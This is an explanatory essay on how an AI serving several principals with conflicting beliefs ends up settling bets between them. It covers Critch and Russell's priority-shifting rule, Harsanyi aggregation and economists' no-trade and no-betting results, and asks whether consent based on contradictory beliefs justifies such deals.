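# Should an AI let the people it serves effectively bet against each other?

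## How an AI shared by people who disagree comes to settle bets between them

An AI system can act for more than one party at a time. A couple may own one household robot, a team may share one office assistant, several companies may rely on one security system, and two governments may have to choose between running a powerful system together and building one each. People who share a system often want different things from it. They may also disagree about facts, such as what the system will come across in its work, how well its actions will succeed, or what will happen next year. When they do, a plan that looks good to all of them can contain a bet between them, even an unintended one, with the AI's help as the stake.

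A party that an agent acts for is usually called a *principal*. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating AI agents that answer to different parties, applies the word to any person, team, organisation or automated system on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. Trustees, lawyers and company directors already have several principals at once, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, although agency law has concentrated on what an agent owes to one principal and offers less guidance on conflicts among several. With an AI, the principals can also, at least in theory, settle in advance and in full detail what it will do, which makes it possible to work out mathematically which plans they would agree on.

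### A cake of unknown colour

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains the idea with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon be in front of a cake and will give it all to Alice, all to Bob, or half to each. Each of them values getting no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. These numbers are *utilities*, which measure how good an outcome is for a principal. Neither of them cares what colour the cake is, but they have different *beliefs* about it, meaning they give different probabilities to the ways the world might be. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and gives 10% to green, while Bob gives 10% to red and 90% to green.

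Before anyone sees the cake, Alice and Bob must agree on the robot's *policy*, a complete plan for what it will do after everything it might observe. One policy is to cut the cake in half whatever its colour, which gives each of them a utility of 20 for certain. Another is to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. To compare the policies, each principal works out an *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities weighted by the probabilities that principal assigns. For Alice, the colour-dependent policy comes to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob's calculation is the same with the colours swapped, so his expected utility is also 27, and both prefer this policy to the even split.

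Economists call such a change a *Pareto improvement* because at least one person prefers it and nobody considers it worse, each judging by their own beliefs and utility. This one is also a bet on the colour of a cake. The colour didn't matter to anything Alice or Bob wanted until they tied the robot's behaviour to it. Critch and Russell compare this with two friends who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer doesn't otherwise affect either friend, but whoever holds the money now needs to know it.

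All of the gain comes from the disagreement. If the robot instead tossed a fair coin for the whole cake, Alice and Bob would each expect 15, which is worse than the 20 from an even split, because the first half of a cake is worth more to them than the second. They accept winner-takes-all here because each thinks the odds are nine to one in their own favour, though they cannot both be right.

The wager's value depends on when one judges it. *Ex ante*, before the uncertain facts are known, it is worth 27 to each of them by their own beliefs. *Ex post*, once the cake is on the table, one of them has 30 and the other has nothing. The total is 30, but would have been 40 with an even split. People have long disputed whether a gain that appears only ex ante is a real gain. The mathematics below shows what the AI has to do if its principals want every available ex ante gain, without settling that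 dispute.

### Why adding up utilities is not enough

A natural way to program a robot with two owners is to have it maximise the sum of their utilities, perhaps counting one owner more than the other. The classic argument for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he imagined a society in which every member maximises expected utility and a planner does the same on behalf of all. If the planner follows the members' unanimous ex ante preferences, the planner's utility must be a weighted average of theirs (as restated in Pivato and Tchouante, 2024). Under Harsanyi's rule, a shared AI would give each principal a fixed weight and always take the action with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

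Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that the people in Harsanyi's model all face the same lotteries, so they agree on every probability and differ only in what they like. Real disagreements are often about beliefs. Gilboa and his coauthors observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get there.

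The cake example shows what goes wrong when the premise fails. Give Alice's utility a fixed weight *r*, between 0 and 1, and Bob's the remaining 1 − *r*. The robot sees the cake before choosing, so it faces no uncertainty and only has to compare three scores. Giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*), and cutting the cake in half scores 20*r* + 20(1 − *r*), which is always 20. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour. Giving Alice everything beats the even split only when *r* is more than 2/3, and giving Bob everything beats it only when *r* is less than 1/3.

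| Fixed weight on Alice | What the robot does | Worth to Alice ex ante | Worth to Bob ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | everything to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| exactly 1/3 | a tie: everything to Bob, or half each | at most 20 | at least 20 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | half each | 20 | 20 |
| exactly 2/3 | a tie: everything to Alice, or half each | at least 20 | at most 20 |
| above 2/3 | everything to Alice | 30 | 0 |

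No row has 27 for both. When the robot is indifferent between two actions, though, it could let the colour decide, which would start to resemble the wager. With *r* at exactly 1/3, it could cut a red cake in half and give a green one to Bob. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29. However the robot breaks that tie, Alice never gets more than half a cake, so she never expects more than 20. At 2/3, the same limit applies to Bob. Critch and Russell conclude that no fixed weights reproduce the wager, and that every policy that follows from fixed weights is worse than the wager for at least one of the two.

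The trouble comes from when the robot does its adding, not from the adding itself. Suppose Alice and Bob apply equal weights *before* anyone has seen the cake, each judging whole policies by their own beliefs. The wager then scores ½ × 27 + ½ × 27 = 27 and the even split scores 20, so the wager wins. Now suppose the robot sees a red cake and applies the same equal weights again. Giving it all to Alice scores 15 and cutting it in half scores 20, so the robot cuts it in half and abandons the plan that both of its owners wanted. To carry out that plan, the robot needs a different rule when it acts.

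### The rule for shifting priorities

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Critch and Russell worked out the rule that an AI must follow, step by step, if its policy is to have that property. (Critch had derived a first version alone a little earlier; Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses the same cake.)

The AI alternates between observing and acting for some number of steps, and it remembers everything. The principals agree about what the AI can observe and do, but they may disagree about anything else: the state of the world, how the AI's actions will change it, how reliable the AI's sensors are, and how good each outcome would be. Formally, each principal's outlook is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of acting in a world that is only partly visible. The result covers any number of principals,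 but two are enough to show how it works.

A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are two starting weights, $w_A$ for Alice and $w_B$ for Bob, such that at every step the AI picks the action that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$w_A \times P_A(\text{observations so far}) \times E_A(\text{action}) \;+\; w_B \times P_B(\text{observations so far}) \times E_B(\text{action})$$

The starting weights are two nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. They reflect how much influence each principal has in the original deal, and they never change.

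$P_A(\text{observations so far})$ is the probability that Alice assigned at the outset to what the AI has since observed, assuming it took the actions it did. Because those actions are assumed, the probability doesn't depend on how well she predicted them.

$E_A(\text{action})$ is Alice's expected utility if the AI takes that action now and sticks to its policy afterwards. The AI calculates it using Alice's beliefs, updated on what the AI has seen, and uses Bob's beliefs in the same way for Bob's half of the sum. It doesn't have to form its own opinion about who is right.

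A principal's *priority weight* is their starting weight multiplied by the probability factor, and it sets how much their expected utility counts in the AI's choice at that moment. Only the ratio between the priority weights matters. If something happens that Alice thought three times as likely as Bob did, her priority weight triples relative to his, and from then on the AI gives more weight to what she wants. Critch and Russell call this bet-settling. In the solo paper, Critch stresses that bet-settling is "forced to occur by Pareto optimality" and not something he added by hand. If the principals refuse the shifting weights, they miss some change that both of them would have welcomed.

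Harsanyi's rule is a special case. When Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to everything the AI observes, so the two probability factors are equal at every step and drop out of the comparison. This leaves a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights.

### Why the rule holds

The proof needs little more than a diagram and a coin flip. Critch told Daniel Filan in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP that the proof is just linear algebra, and that the only special thing about it was bothering to think about it.

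The drawing is a chart with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Every policy is a point on the chart. The AI may also choose between policies at random before it starts. These mixtures fill in the straight lines between the points, so the set of possibilities is a solid shape without dents. For the cake, the outer edge of the shape runs through five corners: (0, 30), (18, 29), (27, 27), (29, 18) and (30, 0). The wager is the middle corner, at (27, 27), and the even split, at (20, 20), lies well inside the edge.

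Now take a straight ruler, tilt it at some angle, and push it outward across the shape until it is about to leave. The last point it touches is the one that maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, and the tilt fixes the weights. Because the shape has no dents, some tilt picks out every point on the outer edge. Hence every Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_A$ times Alice's expected utility plus $w_B$ times Bob's, for some weights, where both of them do their judging ex ante. (The converse needs a little care at the extremes. If Bob's weight is exactly zero, the AI may pass up chances to help him that would cost Alice nothing.)

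We can work out what the AI should do at each step by imagining that someone flips a weighted coin before the start and hides the result from the AI. The coin lands heads with probability $w_A$ and tails with probability $w_B$. If it lands heads, the world works the way Alice believes and the AI's only task is to serve her. If it lands tails, the same holds for Bob. The AI's expected score is then $w_A$ times Alice's expected utility plus $w_B$ times Bob's, which is the sum from the chart. So we can find a Pareto-optimal policy for two people who disagree by finding the best policy in a single decision problem where the AI doesn't know how the coin landed.

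The textbook solution to problems of that sort, due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, is to do whatever maximises your expected score at each step, given everything you have seen and assuming you will keep doing so. The AI never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about it. If it observes things that Alice expected and Bob did not, heads becomes more likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, the probability of heads is proportional to $w_A \times P_A(\text{observations so far})$. These probabilities are the priority weights, and putting them into Bellman's solution gives the rule.

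The coin is a fiction, and Critch admits it is an odd one. It ties the question of whose picture of the world is right to the question of whose wishes the AI should serve. Philosophers usually keep such questions of fact and value apart, since knowing the colour of a cake, for example, does not make anyone more deserving of cake. The two are tied here because each principal was willing to give up influence in the situations they thought unlikely in return for more influence in those they thought likely.

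Economists knew the same arithmetic from another setting. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a lecture on computational economics, describes a planner who divides a good each period between two people with different beliefs. The planner's weight on each person changes in the same way as the probability of heads. The division stays constant if the two people's beliefs are identical, but it can become extreme over many periods if they differ. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied who survives in such economies.

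### The rule applied to the cake

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the robot sees a red cake, their priority weights depend on the probability each gave to red. Alice gave it 0.9, so her weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob gave it 0.1, so his is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it evenly scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, the weights are swapped and Bob gets it. The rule therefore produces the 27/27 policy, which fixed weights could not.

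The starting weights don't have to be equal for this to happen. By the same comparison, the robot carries out the full wager for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, or roughly 18% to 82%. If her weight is between 1/19 (about 5%) and 2/11, she gets only half of a red cake, while Bob still gets all of a green one, which is the (18, 29) corner of the chart. Below 1/19, Bob gets the whole cake in either colour.

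Each person gains priority when the outcome they expected occurs, even if their opinions don't mirror each other. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they will not. Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the Horsemen appear, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.2, which gives Alice about 82% of the priority. If they don't appear, the factors are 0.1 and 0.8, and Bob gets about 89%.

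In the cake example, Alice and Bob both expect to gain from a bet only if they disagree strongly enough. Suppose they start with equal weights and each assigns the same probability *p* to the colour they expect, Alice to one colour and Bob to the other. The bet is then worth 30*p* to each of them, which beats the certain 20 from splitting the cake only if *p* is more than two-thirds. At 60%, each would expect 18 from the bet, so the robot cuts the cake in half despite their disagreement. At 70%, each would expect 21, so the robot makes the bet. A writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, said in a summary of *Servant of Many Masters* that any difference in beliefs can produce bets that both sides expect to gain from, which is too strong for this example.

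The threshold exists because the robot has only three options, and moving from half a cake to all or nothing is a big jump. Finer options would allow smaller bets. In QuantEcon's model, the planner can divide the good in any proportion and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they get, so each person's share equals their share of the priority weight. If two people started with equal weight and were each 60% sure of opposite colours, they would split the good 60–40, with the larger share going to the one who had favoured the colour that came up. Slight differences of opinion therefore affect what an AI does when it can adjust its help by degrees, but it may take a sharp difference when it has only a few coarse options.

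### What the principals must know and accept

One of the result's two main assumptions is that the principals fix the policy in advance and then keep to it. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has good reason to want to renegotiate, and he will see an even split as fair. Critch and Russell see their result as a guide to writing better contracts, but only if the parties remain willing to uphold a contract after its hidden bets are settled. They leave out the realistic case in which the principals keep some control over the system while it runs.

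Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, studied when a principal who is losing the bet might want to leave the arrangement. They built a small AI that moves around a grid for two principals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ground is slippery, so that one move in five goes astray. The researchers first ran the AI in a world where moves always succeed. It headed for goal 2, but each successful move multiplied Principal 2's priority weight, relative to Principal 1's, by 0.8. After eight moves the relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the AI turned around and headed for goal 1. When they ran it in the slippery world, the first move went astray. Principal 1 had considered that impossible,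 so Principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero.

At each stage the researchers also simulated the rest of the run 100 times according to the losing principal's beliefs, to estimate what result that principal would still expect. Principal 2 kept expecting a good result until the AI changed direction, when the expectation dropped sharply. This is a toy example with one grid and two simple opinions, but it bears on the assumption of commitment. A principal can lose priority for some time without seeing anything alarming in the AI's behaviour, and then suddenly have a strong motive to pull out.

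The other big assumption is that the principals know each other's beliefs, know that the others know theirs, and still don't want to change their minds. Without this, they may no longer want to bet. If Alice learned that Bob had peeked into the bakery, she would treat his 90% as evidence about the cake rather than as a mistake to profit from. Critch lists this as a problem the rule does not solve: someone who suspects that the other side is better informed might prefer to buy the information, perhaps with some of their starting weight.

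A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann raises doubt about whether sensible people can be in that position. He proved that if two people began with the same probabilities, and their present opinions are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be the same. Filan put this line of work to Critch, who answered that people do not begin with the same probabilities, because they differ in genes, culture and education, and their ways of forming beliefs took shape before they met. That seems right, but Critch also doubted that two people in a dispute often have common knowledge of what they disagree about. They may agree that the issue is whether some loss of privacy will distress people, without noticing that they mean different things by distress. In his experience, longer talk always turns up some confusion of this kind or some difference in information. This is a good reply to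 Aumann, but it is also a problem for the theorem about shared AIs, which requires the principals to have common knowledge that Critch doubts they often have.

In the 2018 NIPS reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues, one referee objected that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. A couple can talk through a policy before agreeing to it, but a popular system may have millions of principals. *Governing AI Agents* argues that getting informed and specific consent from each of them would be highly impractical, if it is possible at all.

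### Why anyone would want such a policy, and why Critch does not recommend it

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. "Serve Alice and ignore Bob" meets it, since any change in Bob's favour would make Alice worse off. The rule does not fix the starting weights or account for each principal's *fallback*, meaning what that principal can expect if the principals don't agree on a shared AI.

The fallback is nevertheless Critch's main reason for caring about Pareto improvements. Suppose that Alice could get 22 by buying her own robot. She would reject an even split of the shared robot's cake, worth 20 to her, but accept the wager, worth 27. A plan that leaves improvements unused may needlessly give someone less than their fallback, and then the cooperation never starts. In the household example, that means buying a second robot. Critch and Russell had in mind two countries that cannot agree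 on a joint AI and race to build separate military ones, which leaves each side less time to make its AI safe.

That argument is about why people would agree to cooperate, and it does not show that the result is a good way to treat them. The same NIPS referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since in practice they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. Critch largely shares the worry. He told Filan that he does not take the result as a statement of what ought to happen ("I don't think that's how you should do things") and described it as partly a negative result. Someone who pursues only cooperation may, on purpose or by accident, exploit people's differences in belief by having them bet against each other through the policy. People with accurate beliefs benefit from that, while people with mistaken ones end up worse off for having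 agreed to cooperate.

Critch saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness and said he did not yet know how to balance the two. He hoped designers would find ways for principals to share information first, so they enter the deal on more even terms. When Filan asked how the research might make the world worse, Critch imagined somebody simply running the formula. Everyone would sign up because the arrangement looks excellent by their own beliefs, and then those whose beliefs were wrong would "end up getting really screwed over".

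## What makes an agreement a bet

People who disagree make deals every day, and most of what they gain has nothing to do with the disagreement. A shared AI can therefore do a great deal for Alice and Bob without having them bet. Identifying the bets requires finding the source of each gain, which may be different tastes, spreading risk, conflicting beliefs, or one party knowing something the other does not.

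### Fruit, oil and a start-up

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) uses three stories to distinguish the first three. In the fruit story, Alice and Bob each have one apple and one banana. Alice likes one apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes one banana as much as two apples. They swap, leaving Alice with two apples and Bob with two bananas, and both are happier.

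In the oil story, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Neither minds risk, so each values a gamble at its average payout. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill will take both if it isn't. Each now expects 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, instead of a certain $1.

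Mathematically, these are the same trade. Let $x_1$ stand for apples in the fruit story and for dollars held if oil is expensive in the oil story. Let $x_2$ stand for bananas, or for dollars held if oil is cheap. Then in both stories the two people's utilities are

$$u_A = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 \qquad u_B = \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2$$

and everyone starts with one unit of each. Trading takes both people from 1 to 4/3.

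The formulas don't show whether the 2/3 measures how much someone likes apples or how likely she thinks expensive oil is, but the difference matters. Alice's taste for apples doesn't contradict Bob's taste for bananas, so a bystander has no reason to talk either of them out of the swap. Ann and Bill, however, disagree about the price of oil, and they can't both be right. If Alice gets nothing from bananas and Bob gets nothing from apples, the swap makes even more sense. But if Ann is certain that oil will be expensive and Bill is certain that it won't, one of them will find out within a year that they were wrong.

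A small loss during the exchange also affects the two trades differently. If a little of the fruit spoils during the swap, Alice and Bob can still both come out ahead. If a broker takes a few cents from Ann and Bill, they end up with less than the $2 they started with between them, so at least one of them must lose on average, whatever the true probability is.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that beliefs are less personal than tastes. The standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, infers both a person's utilities and their probabilities from their choices. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists nevertheless accepted personal utilities but balked at personal probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues answer that people use the two differently. Someone who hopes to retire to Greenland in twenty years might ask an expert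 how warm it will be, and would value the answer because it isn't just the expert's taste. Nobody asks an expert to tell them whether they like bananas. Gilboa and colleagues also reject the view that probabilities are measurable facts on which all rational people would agree. That may be true of coin tosses, but there is no accepted way to measure the chance of a war next year, and people who have thought hard about such questions still disagree.

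In the third story, Agnes has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it works and lose the $1 million invested if it doesn't. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and doesn't mind risk, puts it at 0.3. He provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his own estimate, his expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Agnes may get $5 million and can't lose any money.

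Agnes and Barry disagree more widely than Ann and Bill do, but their deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes gains if it is above zero. They would both sign if they both put the chance at 0.3, or both at 0.9. This is *risk sharing*, a deal that reduces someone's exposure to uncertainty and that the parties could justify even if they held the same belief. The disagreement makes the deal harder to reach, because by Agnes's estimate Barry gains $4.4 million on average for taking on a small risk.

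No shared belief would make both Ann and Bill expect to gain from their trade. If both thought the chance of expensive oil was 1/2, they would expect to break even, and at any other shared figure one of them would expect to lose. Their trade is a *speculative Pareto improvement*, which means that everybody favours it only because their beliefs conflict.

### A definition, and what it misses

Informally, Gilboa and colleagues describe a bet as a transfer of resources that doesn't come from production, different tastes or risk sharing. Their formal definition covers a world with a single good, money. Everyone wants more of it, nobody likes risk for its own sake, and nobody cares how much the others have. Write $g_i(s)$ for what person *i* has in situation *s* without the deal, and $f_i(s)$ for what that person has with it. The deal is a bet if it meets these conditions:

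- Everyone whom the deal affects strictly prefers *f* to *g*, judging by their own beliefs.
- In every situation, the people affected have no more in total than they had before: $\sum_i f_i(s) \le \sum_i g_i(s)$.
- Each of them starts from a position without risk, meaning that $g_i(s)$ is the same in every situation.

With only one good, differences in taste give nobody a reason to trade. The condition on totals rules out production, and the riskless start rules out risk sharing, since nobody has a risk to shed. The oil trade meets every condition. So does the cake wager, if slices of cake count as money, because there is one cake whatever its colour and each person starts with a riskless half. The start-up doesn't meet the condition on totals, because a successful company makes $10 million that did not exist before.

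Read literally, the definition excludes most real bets. Two friends who bet on a football match also live with the risk of illness or a stock market crash, so neither starts from a riskless position. The paper suggests fixing this by letting people's starting wealth vary, as long as it varies independently of the match.

Production is a bigger difficulty for a shared AI, since people usually want one to make or do things. Suppose that Alice and Bob would have no cake unless their robot baked one, and that its policy is to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By the definition, this policy isn't a bet when compared with having no cake, because it creates something new in every situation, but it is a bet when compared with cutting the same cake in half. Someone who checks only that each principal does better with the AI than without it will miss the bet. To find it,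 one has to hold fixed what the AI produces and look at how the policy divides it.

Sometimes a bet can't be separated from a productive investment. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have a guaranteed income of two units, which they can put into a joint investment. The investment pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in one situation, Bart 3 and Abigail nothing in another, and 4 to each of them in a third. Abigail is sure the first will happen and Bart is sure of the second, so both invest. In either of those situations, the investment turns their four units into three and gives them all to one person. This is worse than an ordinary wager, which wastes nothing. But it falls outside the definition because they would have eight units in total in the third situation, even though both of them rule it out.

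An AI's help also comes in many forms, which its principals value differently. A robot that works on Alice's garden on dry weekends and repairs Bob's kitchen on wet ones may be doing each job when it is easiest. But if Alice expects a dry summer and Bob a wet one, the arrangement may also be a bet on the weather. A definition of a bet that includes only one good can't distinguish the bet from the convenient scheduling.

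### Why people with the same starting point should not bet

Different information can lead two people to the same probabilities as an honest difference of opinion would. According to Morris (2009), *Trade and Information*, economists did not clearly distinguish the two before the 1970s. An example from Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, shows why the distinction matters. Two people consider every possible weighting of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. These are the same probabilities as Ann's and Bill's, so the two could agree on the same bet. But if they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out what the other saw. Both then move to 1/2 and no longer have a reason to bet against each other.

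The example becomes harder if neither person knows how many tosses the other saw. Three heads and one tail also lead to 2/3, so someone who reports that number may have seen one toss or four. The other person should revise their own number after hearing it, but perhaps only part of the way. They can then compare their revised numbers, and Aumann's theorem implies that they will continue this exchange until the numbers are equal.

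The theorem applies when two people have the same starting probabilities, or *prior*, and their present probabilities are *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Alice's probability must be the same number, say 2/3, in every situation that fits their common knowledge, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. So if she forgot her private evidence and kept only the common knowledge, her probability would be an average of 2/3s, which is 2/3. Bob's probability would also stay the same if he kept only the common knowledge. But two people with the same prior who know only the same things must have the same probability, so Bob's is 2/3 too.

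Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea to trade. They assume that nobody likes risk and that the traders start where no Pareto improvement is left. Each trader then receives private information. The traders may disagree about which outcomes are likely, but they agree on how likely each piece of information is given each outcome. Under these conditions, if it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade, nobody gains from it, and people who dislike risk will not trade. People who share a prior and start without risk have no mutual gain available to begin with, so they should never bet with each other.

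The intuition is that another person's willingness to take your bet is a bad sign for you. When nobody needs insurance, the only reason to trade is the hope of gaining at someone else's expense, and a person who accepts your bet presumably knows something that makes it good for them. A footnote credits the economist Milton Harris with calling this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him.

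The inference can take several steps, as an example from the same paper shows. Two traders, Yes and No, consider a one-dollar bet on a claim. Yes wins if the claim is true, and No wins if it isn't. There are five possible signals about the claim, and each trader learns only roughly which one occurred. They agree on all the probabilities below.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and a true claim | Chance of this signal and a false claim | What Yes learns | What No learns |
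|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Yes knows that it was 3 or 4, which makes the claim 2/3 likely to be true. No knows that it was 2 or 3, which makes the claim 2/3 likely to be false. Both want to bet. At first, Yes seems to learn nothing from No's acceptance, since the bet would also look attractive to No after signal 4.

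But No would refuse after signal 1, which makes the claim 80% likely to be true. So if Yes had learned "1 or 2" and found No willing to bet, Yes could conclude that the signal was 2, which favours No, and would refuse too. By the same reasoning from the other end, No would refuse after learning "4 or 5". When the signal is 3, Yes knows only that it was 3 or 4, but can see that No would refuse after 4. The bet can therefore go ahead only after 3, when the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Neither side then gains on average, so anyone even slightly averse to risk will decline.

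Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) showed in *Don't Bet on It* that if two people share a prior, and each knows what kind of evidence the other could have, merely discussing whether a bet is acceptable will reveal enough to make it unacceptable.

### Why people bet anyway

People do bet. Morris considers the volume of trade on financial markets too large to explain unless beliefs are among the motives. The evidence in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that people can often predict how someone else will go on disagreeing with them, even after telling that person the prediction. People with a shared prior could not do this, because the listener would correct for the prediction. The post adds that the result holds under many slight departures from perfect rationality, but not under large differences in priors.

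Critch's answer is that real people lack both common priors and common knowledge of what they disagree about. He told Filan that people fall far short of Aumann's conditions. If the theorem requires a score of 1 on some measure of agreement, he said, people reach something like 0.3. He didn't measure this, but he seems right that the gap is large.

The two missing conditions have different consequences. If Alice and Bob have different priors, they can understand each other perfectly and still want to bet. In an example from Morris, Alice privately sees a signal about which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. She thinks such signals are right three times in four, and Bob thinks they are right two times in three. They agree that she will name an outcome and that Bob will pay her $24 if she is right, while she will pay him $60 if she is wrong. She expects to gain 3/4 × $24 − 1/4 × $60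 = $3, and he expects to gain 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $24 = $4. Bob knows that Alice has seen something he hasn't, and he has allowed for it. They disagree about how good her evidence is. Principals could easily disagree in this way about an AI's sensors, as they do in Critch's original version of the cake example, where they disagree about what colour the robot will perceive.

If people bet because they lack common knowledge, the bet may rest on a misunderstanding. The Yes and No traders share a prior, and they bet only if they stop reasoning too early. Two people might likewise bet because they mean different things by a word. Once the parties understand the situation, at least one will want to withdraw. So Critch's reply explains why bets happen, but it doesn't show that the parties would stand by them after a longer conversation.

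### The recording software

Critch used the interview he was giving as an example of a bet inside ordinary cooperation. Suppose, he told Filan, that he knows little about the online tool recording them, and assumes it will respect his privacy because most software companies are reasonably careful with data. Suppose also that Filan knows the company is terrible, and knows that Critch doesn't. Critch agrees to the interview, and later finds out that someone has downloaded the recording and recovered his neighbour's conversations from faint background sound. He described the agreement as two bets, in which each man bet that he would like the plan, and Critch lost his bet.

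If both men had read the same things about the company, but Filan were suspicious and Critch trusting, their disagreement would be an honest difference of opinion. The plan would be the same, and so would the harm if it went wrong. In Critch's version, Filan profits from a fact that he could have mentioned. The rule for shifting priorities treats the two cases alike because it takes each principal's probabilities as given, wherever they came from.

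Critch can't rely on the no-trade theorem here either. In a pure wager, the other side's eagerness is a warning. But Filan has an obvious innocent reason to want the interview, so Critch can infer very little about the software from his eagerness. Milgrom and Stokey rule out such reasons by assuming that the parties start with nothing to gain from a trade except by betting. That assumption rarely holds for two principals who want to share an AI, because the AI is useful to both of them. A principal who is hiding something can therefore conceal it more easily than a gambler can.

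A natural way to sort the cases is to have the parties share their evidence and see whether they still disagree, but some evidence is hard to share. Filan pointed out that Critch had a better idea than he did of what Critch would be like on a podcast, perhaps from a lifetime of conversations that Critch could not hand over. Critch noted that people also change their minds just by thinking. Two parties may therefore still disagree after sharing evidence only because one of them hasn't thought the matter through.

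### Open bets and buried ones

Ann and Bill know that they are betting, so each can ask why the other is so keen, look up forecasts, and decide how much to risk. Critch had no such chance in the recording example, because as far as he knew, he was only agreeing to an interview.

A bet can also be hard to notice in a policy. Alice and Bob could spot theirs because the cake policy fits in a sentence. But if an AI makes only ten observations, each with two possible results, its policy has to cover 1,024 sequences, any of which may shift priority from one principal to another. The theorem about shared AIs assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy. They could have that, in the sense that they have all read the same document, and still not notice which clauses are bets.

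This removes the safeguard that Geanakoplos and Sebenius described, which is that talking over a proposed bet reveals what each side knows. Here nobody has proposed a bet, so people only discuss whether the AI will be useful, agree that it will, and sign.

A policy may contain a hidden bet if it divides benefits according to something nobody cares about in itself, such as the colour of a cake. Milgrom and Stokey call such facts payoff-irrelevant. They show that people who dislike risk and agree on how to read the evidence have no reason to bet on these facts, as long as they can make deals about the things that do matter. If they can't, they may use an irrelevant fact as a proxy for one that matters. Suppose two farmers share an AI that controls irrigation, and it sends more water to the northern farm whenever a distant weather station reports no rain. Neither farmer cares about the weather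 station itself, but if its readings tend to match conditions on the northern farm and there are no sensors in the fields, the arrangement may be insurance against drought. It is a bet if the farmers would drop it once they agreed on what the readings meant.

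## Whether consent based on contradictory beliefs justifies a deal

If the two farmers' arrangement is a bet, the fact that both want it is weak evidence that both will gain. Economists ordinarily approve of a deal when both parties judge that it will make them better off and nobody else loses, because they treat each person as the judge of their own good. This reasoning works for a swap of fruit but not for a bet, because each farmer's judgement depends on a belief about the weather station as well as on a wish for water. The two beliefs conflict, so at least one farmer is mistaken about something that the whole gain depends on.

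Economists developed this objection over about twenty-five years. In a 1989 paper on taxing short-term speculation, Joseph Stiglitz distinguished trade based on tastes from trade based on beliefs. According to Gilboa and colleagues, he did so to argue that the inefficiencies such a tax creates might not be very troubling. Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, gives an example in which one person's gain is another's loss. Two people want the only umbrella, and there is a 50% chance of rain. Whoever gets it comes out ahead if it rains, and the other comes out ahead if it doesn't. If one person secretly finds out what the weather will be, that person always wins. The knowledge moves a gain from one person to the other without producing anything, and any money spent to get it is a loss to the pair. Stiglitz grants that such trades can bring gains ex ante, but says the significance of those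 gains is open to question.

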